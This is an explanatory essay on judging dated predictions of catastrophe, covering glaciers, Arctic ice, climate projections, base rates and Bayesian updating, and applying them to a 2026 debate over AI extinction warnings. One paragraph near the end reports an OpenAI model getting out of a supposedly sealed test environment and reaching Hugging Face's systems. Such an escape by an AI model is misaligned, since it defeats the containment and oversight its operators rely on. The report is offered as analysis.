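The forecast was correct as a deadline, but the glacier disappeared about six years earlier than predicted. Very small glaciers can melt faster towards the end because the dark rock around them absorbs sunlight and warms the edges of the ice. In Glacier National Park, shade and drifting snow have instead slowed the melting.

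Ramírez's team had measured the thickness of the ice with radar, which gave them an important advantage over Hall and Fagre. They were also forecasting the end of a single thin glacier that was losing mass almost every year, and only a short time ahead.

Researchers in Papua, Indonesia, used a similar method. In 2010 a team that included Thompson drilled through the ice near Puncak Jaya, the highest mountain between the Himalayas and the Andes, and left a measuring stake in the bedrock. As the ice melted, more of the stake showed. Donaldi Permana and colleagues reported in 2019 that the thinning had become about five times faster, partly because of the strong El Niño of 2015–2016, and that the glaciers would probably disappear within a decade. Indonesia's weather agency, BMKG, gave 2026 as the likely year.

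BMKG estimated in late 2024 that the ice was about 4 metres thick, down from 32 metres in 2010. At that average loss of 2 metres a year, the remaining ice would be gone by about the end of 2026. Its area had fallen from 0.23 square kilometres in 2022 to between 0.11 and 0.16. In 2025 the World Meteorological Organization expected the last of it to disappear in 2026 or soon after.

If any ice survives into 2027, the 2026 date will have failed, while Permana and colleagues' forecast will have another two years to run. Either way, the error will be much smaller than the one for Glacier National Park. Extrapolation worked fairly well in Papua because it used ice thickness and only a few metres of ice remained. Thompson helped to produce both this forecast and the failed one for Kilimanjaro, so the forecaster's temperament can't explain the difference in accuracy.

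### Seventeen projections of global temperature

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) studied predictions of how much the whole planet would warm, which are less dramatic but more important. They found 14 projections in 11 papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. They then compared each projection with the temperatures recorded after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest.

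A temperature projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues used a second test based on forcing, the extra heating in watts per square metre that greenhouse gases and other influences cause:

*implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in human forcing)*

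The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In an invented example, a model projects 0.9°C of warming from an extra 1.8 watts, but the real world receives only 1.2 watts and warms by 0.6°C. The projected warming is 50 percent too high, but the model passes the second test because it and the planet both warm by 0.5°C per watt.

| Test | Consistent with observations | Too high | Too low |
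|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

The first row shows how accurate the projections were as forecasts, and the second comes closer to showing how accurate the models' physics was. In a critique, the economist McKitrick (2020) makes the same division and notes that the emissions figures come from social and economic projections made outside the climate model. Physicists are therefore not to blame for errors in those figures, but a government that relied on a projection would have needed both the emissions and the physics to be right. Most of the historical projections overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million.

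The best-known case is the projection that NASA climate scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. The scenario he considered most plausible had about 54 percent more warming than occurred. Its forcing grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing, mainly because he overestimated methane and ozone-depleting chemicals. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 21 percent too much warming per unit of forcing. This is within the uncertainty, so the projection passes the second test, although the overestimated emissions explain only part of the error.

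The rise from 10 to 14 also overstates the improvement. A projection counted as consistent if the 95 percent range for its difference from the observations included zero, and uncertainty in estimates of past forcing widens that range. Hausfather and colleagues also calculated a skill score, in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests.

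Some of the early models were also right partly by luck. Several from the 1970s left out the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. These errors roughly cancelled out. Even so, a score of 0.69 is impressive for projections that began when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

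None of these projections was of a catastrophe. They show that researchers can predict a global average, which smooths out much of the local variation that made the forecasts for single glaciers fail, but not that anyone can predict when a famine will happen.

### Do scientists usually understate?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err on the side of caution. In their account, scientists value restraint and fear looking alarmist, so they demand stronger evidence for a dramatic result than for a mild one. The paper found that the IPCC had underestimated several changes, especially in its physical science volumes.

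In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but it left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because it could not model this well. In 2013 it included an estimate of that acceleration and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres for the last two decades of the century. Before 2007, climate models also showed Arctic ice shrinking too slowly.

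The ozone layer is a stronger example because the damage had already begun. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that chlorofluorocarbons would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the world's ozone, then lowered this to 5–9 percent in 1982 and 2–4 percent in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. The models behind the estimates had left out chemical reactions that occur on the surfaces of cloud particles and release the chlorine that destroys ozone.

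These cases show that official assessments can be too mild, but not how often they are. Brysse and her co-authors chose examples that bore on their argument, and a model can be too mild simply because it lacks a process, even if its makers don't shy away from dramatic claims. The IPCC assessment that gave the low sea level range also overstated the danger with its 2035 date. Hansen's projection was too high as well, and Wadhams and Maslowski, who were also scientists, overstated the loss of sea ice. The tendency to understate seems most plausible for large committees, where a dramatic claim normally has to survive many objections, and much less plausible for individuals speaking to reporters.

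### How people compile lists of failed predictions

In September 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that opposes most climate regulation, published *Wrong Again: 50 Years of Failed Eco-pocalyptic Predictions*. Myron Ebell and Steve Milloy compiled it mainly from newspaper clippings. It includes Ehrlich's predictions of famine, several 1970s warnings of a new ice age, and Gore's statements about the Arctic.

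Most of the forecasts on the list are real, and readers can check the wording because Ebell and Milloy reproduced the clippings. Many came from people with respected positions in science or government. Newspapers covered them prominently and seldom returned to them after the date had passed.

It also includes items that are not failures. Warnings from 1974 about the ozone layer and from 1980 about acid rain concerned real damage, which governments later reduced by restricting the chemicals and pollution responsible. Another item is Hansen's supposed prediction that Manhattan's West Side Highway would be under water by 2019. Bob Reiss, the journalist who reported the conversation, later said he had misremembered it. He had asked Hansen what the street would look like in 40 years, not 20, if carbon dioxide doubled.

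Fabius Maximus compiled its list by asking readers for documented forecasts of an event with a date, "the sooner the target date, the better". It left out the IPCC's projections because they depend on scenarios. That rule excludes most of what climate scientists publish about the future but allows statements such as the ecologist Guy McPherson's 2017 prediction that no humans would be left by the middle of 2026. The list does include a few forecasts that were proving accurate so far, and the post praises the IPCC's work on physical science.

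In 1989 Noel Brown, a UN environmental official, warned that rising seas could wipe out whole nations if the world did not reverse global warming by 2000. That year was his deadline for action, though people often quote it as the date by which the nations would be gone. He gave no date for the flooding, so nobody can judge whether the prediction failed or came true.

### Why neither misses nor hits give a base rate

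A base rate is the share of cases in a reference class, or set of comparable past cases, in which the event happened. Calculating it requires finding the hits and the misses in the same way. CEI searched for misses, so its list would contain no hits however good the full record was. A campaigner who listed Chacaltaya, the ozone hole and the 1970s temperature projections would leave out the misses.

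Combining the critics' list of misses with the supporters' list of hits doesn't give a reliable base rate. Suppose that people made 200 dated warnings and 40 came true, a base rate of 20 percent. If critics find half of the 160 misses and supporters find a tenth of the 40 hits, the combined list has 80 misses and 4 hits, a success rate of less than 5 percent. If the supporters search harder and find all 40 hits, the rate rises to 33 percent, even though the warnings are the same.

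News coverage makes the distortion worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) lists headlines from news stories that judged forecasters only after something extreme had happened, such as "He told us so" in The Guardian after the financial crisis. Someone who predicts a crash every year will look brilliant by that test, because nobody checks the predictions for years without one. Lists of failed predictions have the opposite bias, since they include only predictions that didn't come true.

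Hausfather and colleagues came closer to a fair count because they chose papers by their content and kept the projections that turned out wrong. But three of their 17 projections came from Hansen's 1988 paper, so the 17 were not independent tests. A comparable study of catastrophe predictions would have to take every dated warning from a fixed set of sources, separate deadlines for action from forecasts of events, and decide how to treat warnings that people heeded, all before looking up what happened.

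## What past failures say about the next prediction of catastrophe

In September 2026 a former employee of the AI company Anthropic wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Critics replied with lists of failed predictions of catastrophe, as others had done in response to climate warnings. Past failures are a good reason to doubt the next dated forecast, particularly one from the same people or by the same method, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a danger exists.

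### The argument from track record

People usually make this argument in a sentence or two. A careful version has four premises:

1. People have made many dated predictions of catastrophe.
2. All or nearly all of those whose dates have passed were wrong.
3. The new prediction resembles the old ones in whatever made them fail.
4. The probability of a new case should start near the success rate of the cases it resembles, and only strong evidence about the new case should move it far from there.

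The conclusion is that, without such evidence, the new prediction is very probably wrong.

This version uses old failures as a starting point rather than as proof, much as a customer might judge a new promise from a builder who has missed every deadline. The best support for the second premise comes from Rode and Fischbeck, who found that all 48 forecasts in their collection with dates up to the end of 2020 had failed. The collection is not a random sample of warnings, but we can calculate how strong the evidence would be if it were.

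### What 48 failures in 48 trials would prove

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of success from a short record:

*chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)*

With no successes in 48 trials, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is 1 in 50, or 2 percent. The rule starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then gives more weight to the rates that better fit the record. A success rate of 1 percent would produce 48 failures in a row 62 percent of the time, while a rate of 10 percent would do so only 0.6 percent of the time. The estimate is the weighted average of all the possible rates.

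A second calculation finds how high the success rate could be before 48 straight failures became surprising. Statisticians often set the limit at one chance in 20:

*(1 − p)⁴⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 6 percent*

The 2 percent estimate depends on Laplace's starting assumption. Before any trials, his rule gives a probability of one half, which is absurd for the end of civilisation. Another standard assumption, which favours rates near 0 and 100 percent, gives about 1 percent. The 6 percent limit needs no such assumption, but both it and Laplace's rule require 48 independent trials with the same chance of success.

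Even if the trials met those requirements, a 2 percent chance of catastrophe would not be negligible. Whether it justified action would depend on how severe the harm would be and on the cost of preventing it.

### Repeated claims are not new trials

The 48 forecasts were not independent. Some people, such as Prince Charles, made several of them, and forecasters often share data and assumptions. When the loss of ice slowed, Wadhams's successive dates for an ice-free Arctic all failed, and so did Maslowski's.

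In 1968 Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famine, and he kept predicting disaster for decades. When he died in March 2026, Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) called him "never right but never in doubt". A critic who counts each of his statements as a separate failure is mostly counting the same mistaken theory repeatedly.

The table shows how the calculation changes if the 48 forecasts amount to fewer independent trials. The last column gives the chance that all of them would fail if each had a 10 percent chance of coming true.

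| Independent trials | Laplace's rule | 95% upper limit | Chance that all fail at 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 24 | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| 12 | 7% | 22% | 28% |
| 5 | 14% | 45% | 59% |

The record would be strong evidence that such forecasts come true less than 10 percent of the time if it contained 48 independent trials, but weak evidence if it contained 12. The percentages in the lower rows are larger because a few failures leave the success rate very uncertain, not because the danger is greater.

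### The choice of reference class

The answer also depends on which past cases one compares with the new one. All of the following are records of predictions about the future:

| Reference class | Share that came true |
|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of climate catastrophe (Rode and Fischbeck) | 0 of 48 |
| Predictions by the physicist Michio Kaku | 3% |
| Predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil | 7% |
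| 100 technology forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener | about 45% |
| Projections of global temperature (Hausfather and colleagues) | 10 of 17 |

The figures for Kaku and Kurzweil come from Luu, who scored the predictions of well-known futurists. Those for Kahn and Wiener come from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. In a 1967 book, Kahn and Wiener listed 100 innovations that might arrive before 2000 and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They were far too confident, but nearly half of the innovations arrived. Many of the forecasts were so vague that the judges had trouble scoring them.

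A warning about AI could belong in several of these rows, because it is a prediction both of catastrophe and of what a technology will be able to do. Kahn and Wiener's record might help in judging whether a predicted capability will arrive, but not whether it would then cause a disaster, because they forecast inventions, not their consequences.

Grouping forecasts by method may work better than grouping them by subject. Luu attributes many of Kurzweil's misses to his assumption that exponential progress must continue, and Wadhams made a similar assumption about ice loss. The researchers who correctly expected Bolivia's Chacaltaya glacier to vanish had measured its thickness and were forecasting only 15 years ahead. A forecast that extrapolates over several decades therefore deserves more doubt than a short-range forecast based on measurements of what remains.

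There are dozens of past cases if we include those that differ from the new one in important ways, but there may be only two or three that closely resemble it. There are no past cases of civilisation being destroyed, which is why Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts have "by definition, no prior history".

### How much a warning should change a probability

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains that evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the evidence likely. For a warning, the rule is:

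*P(danger, given a warning) = P(warning, given danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(warning)*

Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, so each has a 5 percent chance of being real before anyone comments on it. Three hypothetical forecasters each warn about 40 of the 50 real dangers. They differ only in how often they warn about the other 950.

| Forecaster | False alarm rate | True warnings | False alarms | Chance that a danger is real after a warning |
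|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Excitable | 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Indiscriminate | 80% | 40 | 760 | 5% |

More than four in five of the excitable forecaster's warnings are false alarms, yet each warning means danger is more than three times as likely as usual. People who dismissed this forecaster for usually being wrong would lose useful information.

The indiscriminate forecaster warns just as often when there is no danger as when there is, so the warnings carry no information. After a warning, the probability of danger is still 5 percent. A warning would lower that probability only if the forecaster warned more often when there was no danger than when there was.

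A list of failed predictions includes some of the false alarms but omits the harmless things that nobody warned about, so it cannot show what share of harmless things prompted warnings. A reader needs both that share and the share of real dangers that prompted warnings to distinguish a forecaster who warns too readily from one who is as likely to warn about harmless things as about real dangers.

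### An unreliable forecaster can be right about a danger

In 2018 Ehrlich said in an interview that the collapse of civilisation within decades was a "near certainty". *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), a blog post, argues that his failed famine predictions were a reason for scepticism, since he might still be relying on the same false premises. But one has to examine those premises to find out whether the new prediction is wrong, because the earlier failures do not prove that it is.

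Wadhams's failed forecasts are a good reason to ignore the next date he names. They have almost no bearing on the estimate that the Arctic Ocean will probably have an ice-free September by 2050, because that estimate comes from climate models, which he rejected. Many of the scientists who expected the ice to disappear around mid-century said at the time that his dates were wrong.

A failed forecast can be wrong about the date or the cause. Maslowski and Wadhams were right that warming was removing the ice, but wrong about when it would be gone. Ehrlich was wrong about the cause, since he expected population to outgrow the food supply and the food supply grew faster.

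Forecasters prefer to say that only the date was wrong. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) criticizes Ehrlich for saying this about his own predictions. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of his, who asked, "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before concluding that the reason for expecting it was wrong. No fixed number of years suits every forecast, but anyone can check whether the world is still moving towards the predicted event. The Arctic forecasters have a much better excuse than Ehrlich by that test.

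### Predictions that nobody could see fulfilled

Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can observe the outcome of an apocalyptic forecast only if it fails. So every prediction of human extinction that anyone can look back on has failed, and this would be true no matter how dangerous the world was.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) calculated how far this selection effect might distort estimates of risk, mainly from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. In their example, a volcanic supereruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one.

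In a hypothetical set of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on only 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study the past, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their history. The true chance is 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the eruption, the greater this gap. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history can give no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

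Thomas thinks this is a mistake. He agrees that, once we take our survival for granted, we should expect the historical record to contain unusually few disasters. But our long survival is also evidence that deadly disasters are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel out. If they do, the observed frequency of disasters in a long enough record is a reasonable guide to the true frequency.

For example, suppose, with the same numbers, that the geological record covers 11 periods of a million years each and contains one eruption, which people survived. If eruptions had a 50 percent chance in each period, this record would occur about once in 1,900 tries. If the chance were 1 in 11, it would occur about once in 26. The record is about 72 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is evidence for that rate even though nobody could have observed a fatal eruption.

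Thomas also asks readers to imagine a Martian alive today who learns all about Earth's history. Her existence doesn't depend on what happened on Earth. She could have discovered a fatal eruption in its past, so no selection effect distorts her view. She finds a long record with few eruptions and concludes that they are rare. A person on Earth who knows the same facts has the same evidence, and Thomas sees no reason for the two to disagree.

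His argument is convincing for hazards that have been present throughout human history. It also allows critics to count failed predictions of extinction as evidence. If ten independent warnings had each had a 50 percent chance of coming true, humanity's chance of surviving them all would have been about 1 in 1,000. Survival is therefore strong evidence that such warnings are not usually right. But it is weak evidence about small risks, since ten warnings with a 1 percent chance each would all fail 90 percent of the time. Surviving past volcanoes is also no evidence about the risk from a technology that did not exist then. Thomas himself notes that there is little evidence for judging a new kind of catastrophe.

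Selection effects of this kind can excuse only failed forecasts of something close to extinction, not those about glaciers and sea ice. If the Arctic Ocean had lost its summer ice in 2013, satellites would have recorded it and scientists would have published the figures. If the glaciers in Glacier National Park had vanished by 2020, visitors could have seen the bare rock. Even the famines that Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of witnesses.

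### Warnings that fail because people act on them

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails because people acted on it. Anyone who excuses a failed forecast this way should be able to show that people acted after the warning and that the harm would otherwise have happened.

The ozone layer passes this test. Scientists foresaw in the 1970s that industrial chemicals would damage it (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020, *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*). In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals. Ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere peaked in 1993 and has slowly declined since.

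In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) simulated an atmosphere without the treaty to find out what it had prevented. By 2013 the simulated ozone loss was much greater than in reality, with a deep ozone hole over the Arctic as well as the Antarctic. In other simulations without the treaty, the ultraviolet index, which measures how strongly sunlight burns the skin, more than doubles at some latitudes by the middle of this century. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* checks such simulations against long-term ground-level readings.

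This defence is easy to abuse, because the harm that a treaty prevents can only be simulated, and a good outcome that follows a warning may have had nothing to do with it. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, the policy researcher Roger Pielke (2022) disputes a popular example. Luke Kemp and colleagues had written that the idea of "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun, helped to bring about nuclear disarmament after 1983. Pielke quotes the historian Lawrence Badash, who found that the Reagan administration instead claimed to be preventing a nuclear winter by continuing its arms build-up.

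### Did action save the Arctic ice?

The Montreal Protocol also slowed the loss of Arctic sea ice, although it wasn't designed to, because the chemicals it controls are powerful greenhouse gases. England and Polvani (2023), in *The Montreal Protocol is delaying the occurrence of the first ice-free Arctic*, measured the effect in the same climate model Jahn and colleagues had used for their 40 runs. For both medium and high emissions of other gases, they compared ten runs that included the treaty with ten in which the chemicals kept increasing by 3.5 percent a year from 1985.

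Under medium emissions, the treaty delayed the first ice-free September by almost 15 years. The Arctic became ice-free earlier in all ten model runs without the treaty than in any run with it. Under high emissions, the delay was about seven years. Preventing the release of one tonne of the chemicals saved about 7,000 square metres of ice, compared with about 3 square metres for a tonne of carbon dioxide. An extra set of runs showed that the delay came entirely from reduced greenhouse warming, not from protecting the ozone layer.

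The Montreal Protocol does not excuse the missed Arctic dates. It came into force in 1989, almost two decades before Maslowski named 2013, so his and Wadhams's warnings cannot have caused it. Its effects were also already part of the ice record that they extended to make their forecasts.

The effect was also too small. By 2020 the treaty had preserved slightly more than half a million square kilometres of September ice. Without that ice, the average extent in September 2020 would have been about 3.4 million square kilometres instead of 3.9 million, still more than three times the ice-free threshold. Even in model runs without the treaty, the first ice-free summers came around 2030 or later. England and Polvani estimate that if the chemicals had increased by 7 percent a year, the top of the plausible range, the ocean might have become ice-free around the time they were writing, still too late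 for the forecasts of an ice-free summer by 2013, 2016 or 2020.

Cuts in carbon dioxide cannot explain the misses either. The world kept emitting 40 billion tonnes a year, or roughly 240 billion tonnes between Maslowski's forecast in December 2007 and September 2013. If every country had instead stopped emitting on the day he spoke, the rule of 3 square metres per tonne implies that this would have saved about 0.7 million square kilometres of ice. The actual extent in September 2013 was 4.2 million square kilometres above the threshold.

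Emissions cuts don't explain the failed forecasts for Glacier National Park either. Hall and Fagre found that glaciers in the basin they studied took 10 to 25 years to respond to changes in the climate, so cuts made after their 2003 paper could have had little effect by 2020. According to Hall, the actual warming was faster than in the scenario behind the 2030 date. The forecasts for the park and the Arctic failed because of their methods.

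### The dispute over AI warnings

After the AI warnings of September 2026, people repeatedly argued from the track record of past predictions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. Evan Hubinger, an engineer at the company, put the risk at 10 percent or more.

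Two days later, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) placed Coxon's warning next to quotations from Ehrlich and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. The three are not comparable. Ehrlich forecast famine by a date that has passed. In the Thunberg quotation, climate change will wipe out humanity "unless" people stop using fossil fuels within five years, which is a deadline for action. Coxon's date, the end of the decade, hasn't passed. The editorial opens by attributing to him the words "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", but later quotes him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could". The Arctic forecasts lost their qualifications in the same way.

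The political scientist John Mueller makes a stronger case in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) because his examples are better. Between the world wars, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. These were serious people with relevant knowledge, and some were certain. Mueller also points out that the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired.

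Mueller's examples are good evidence against certainty, but less useful for estimating how often warnings come true. People had warned that the next war in Europe would destroy civilisation. The Second World War did not, and armies hardly used the poison gas that people had feared, but it killed tens of millions. Mueller counts the warning as a failure, while Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the war among the prophecies of mass death that came true. They can both be right, because Mueller is judging a claim about the end of civilisation and Alexander is judging one about mass death.

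Mueller also quotes with approval a New York Times editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If fear of nuclear war helped restrain governments, some of the failed warnings helped prevent the war they predicted, and their failure is not evidence that the danger was small. This does not excuse Morgenthau's forecast, because he thought nothing would work.

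Mueller's sharpest criticism is of the 10 percent estimate. If people are still here in ten years, he writes, those who gave the warning can say they were "90 percent right". He is correct that survival would barely test the estimate. Someone who began by thinking the risk was equally likely to be 10 percent or practically zero would, after a safe decade, still give the 10 percent estimate a 47 percent chance of being right. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but people who offer such numbers need to support them with other predictions that could be proved wrong sooner.

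The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his figure of 10 percent, which seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air". He believes that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but thinks that talk of extinction distracts from fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. He equally dismisses forecasts that AI will eliminate all disease in about a decade. If the 10 percent has no basis, it resembles the 2035 date for the Himalayan glaciers, which nobody had calculated. It would then deserve little weight, but the size of the risk would still be unknown.

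Other critics argue from the history of apocalyptic belief. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) calls "the end of the world is nigh" one of humanity's oldest cries. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Old anxieties may explain why people find a warning believable, but they could explain this equally well whether the warning is true or false, so by Bayes' rule the explanation hardly changes the probability of danger.

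In a 2023 essay, Pessimists Archive compared Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. It asked by what date Yudkowsky would admit that he was wrong, and predicted that he never would. The question is fair, because a warning without a date can't be disproved by years passing without a catastrophe. But the essay in effect counts Ehrlich's failures against Yudkowsky, and none of the statements it quotes from Yudkowsky has failed. His main claim depends on someone building a superhuman AI. He also said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they will not reach until about 2027 or 2028.

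Alexander's 2024 post is the best-known reply to such comparisons. It responds to an argument that AI would be safe because people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. Alexander compared this to arguing that AI is a kind of fish because someone once wrongly said that halibut wasn't a fish. One failed warning shows only that warnings can be wrong, which everyone already knew.

He then considered a more reasonable version, in which the coffee example is meant to remind people of many other false alarms. He argued that this version works only if critics can show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. He doubted that anyone had shown this or could. He also pointed out that examples should change a reader's mind very little if they come from someone who went looking for them, because that person could find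 some whatever the truth was.

Alexander applied the same standard to his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander once found this persuasive, but later recognised that it has the same flaw as the coffee argument. Experts have also correctly called many things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

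His reply defeats any argument from a single example, but it is less effective against a collection of dozens of cases such as Rode and Fischbeck's. His own examples, tobacco and lead, show that people often worry too little, so a lack of alarm doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show how often a loud warning of catastrophe turns out to be right.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus worries that people who exaggerated the power of current AI may have created a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" for the day when artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most tasks, really arrives. On this view, false alarms are harmful because they could lead people to ignore later warnings of a danger that may be real.

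The most useful part of the September dispute concerned AI itself. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ball was unimpressed and cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explained that the engineers had switched off the usual safeguards, accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention. Investigators can study the model and the test records to see whether the incident shows a dangerous ability, careless security, or both, but the failure of Ehrlich's famine predictions can't help them answer that question.

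## How to make and judge high-stakes forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 in time to decide what to do about it now. Researchers have tried to judge such forecasts by testing forecasters on events that come sooner, auditing how they reached their conclusions, and paying people who disagree to debate each other. These methods all help a little, mostly by exposing bad forecasts rather than proving good ones.

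### The Sea Ice Outlook

After the record low of 2007 surprised Arctic researchers, they set up the Sea Ice Outlook. Every summer since 2008, its organisers have collected predictions of the average September ice extent, made in early June, July and August. Anyone with a method can enter. Some entrants run computer models of the ice, ocean and air, some fit statistical models to past records, and some rely on judgement.

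Stroeve, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting September sea ice*, analysed 309 forecasts from the first six years, made by about 91 researchers and teams. They squared each error, averaged the squares and took the square root, so that large errors counted heavily. By this measure the forecasts were off by 0.77 million square kilometres. They were only slightly more accurate than extending the straight-line trend of earlier years, which gave an error of 0.80 million. Both did far better than predicting the average of all earlier years, which gave an error of 1.91 million.

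The forecasts were accurate only when the ice stayed near its trend. In 2012 less ice was left than anyone had predicted, and in 2013 more was left than almost anyone had predicted. The table is in millions of square kilometres and uses medians from the Met Office's *Arctic sea ice forecasts* for the first five years and the June medians for the last two.

| September | Median forecast | Observed average |
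|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 2011 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 2012 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 2013 | 4.1 | 5.4 (later revised to 5.2) |
| 2014 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 4.35 | about 4.8 |
| 2026 | 4.45 | above 4.6 |

The low forecast for 2013 followed the record low of 2012, and this pattern is typical. Between 2008 and 2022, the median forecast correlated much more closely with the previous September's ice (0.86) than with the September it was meant to predict (0.27). Yet one year's departure from the trend is almost no help in predicting the next year's.

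In June 2026 the Outlook received 18 forecasts of the average September extent, ranging from 3.84 to 4.80 million square kilometres. (The Met Office's *Briefing on Arctic and Antarctic sea ice* (2026) gives figures 0.38 million higher, to match a European dataset.) The lowest daily extent that September was 4.60 million, according to NSIDC, and the monthly average is always a little higher, so the median forecast was at least 0.15 million too low. Extending the trend since 1979 would have given a less accurate forecast, about 4.1 million. Predicting the average since 2007, about 4.6 million, would have been more accurate than either.

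Much of the September minimum depends on summer weather that nobody can foresee in June. The Met Office finds no significant correlation between sea ice extent in early June and the September minimum, and its statistical predictions gain some skill only by mid-July.

*Predicting September Arctic Sea Ice* (Bushuk, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion by testing 34 models on past years. In these tests, called hindcasts, a model predicts the ice in an earlier September using only data from before that month. With the long-term trend removed, the median hindcast had a correlation with the real ice of 0.79 from 1 June and 0.92 from 1 August. The models also outperformed the trend most in extreme years, including 2012, when the live forecasts had failed.

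Hindcasts, which test a model on past years, usually look better than live forecasts, so a forecast made in public before the event is much better evidence of a model's skill. Bushuk and colleagues suspect that groups with good models were the most likely to volunteer, and that modellers had corrected their models using the same years on which they were tested. Some of the data had also been cleaned up since. The same problem affected Hall and Fagre's glacier model, which fitted the past almost perfectly and then failed.

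Expertise alone didn't help. Scientists at two Colorado institutions run an office pool on the September ice, and their June guesses from 2008 to 2021 had no skill. Maslowski, who had named 2013 and 2016, co-authored the 2024 comparison, and the regional model developed at his school did well in the channels of the Canadian Arctic.

### Scoring probabilities

Most Outlook entries are single numbers. For a forecast with a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier:

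*Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1. In an invented example, four people forecast each year for 20 years whether the September ice will fall below an agreed level, and it does in 14 of those years.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% every year | 0.25 |
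| Ben | 70% every year | 0.21 |
| Carla | 95% every year | 0.27 |
| Dev | 90% in ten years, 50% in the other ten | 0.17 |

Carla's 14 small penalties of 0.05² and six large ones of 0.95² add up to 5.45, and dividing by 20 gives her a score of 0.27. She leaned the right way every time the ice fell below the level, but she did worse than Ann, who never favored either outcome.

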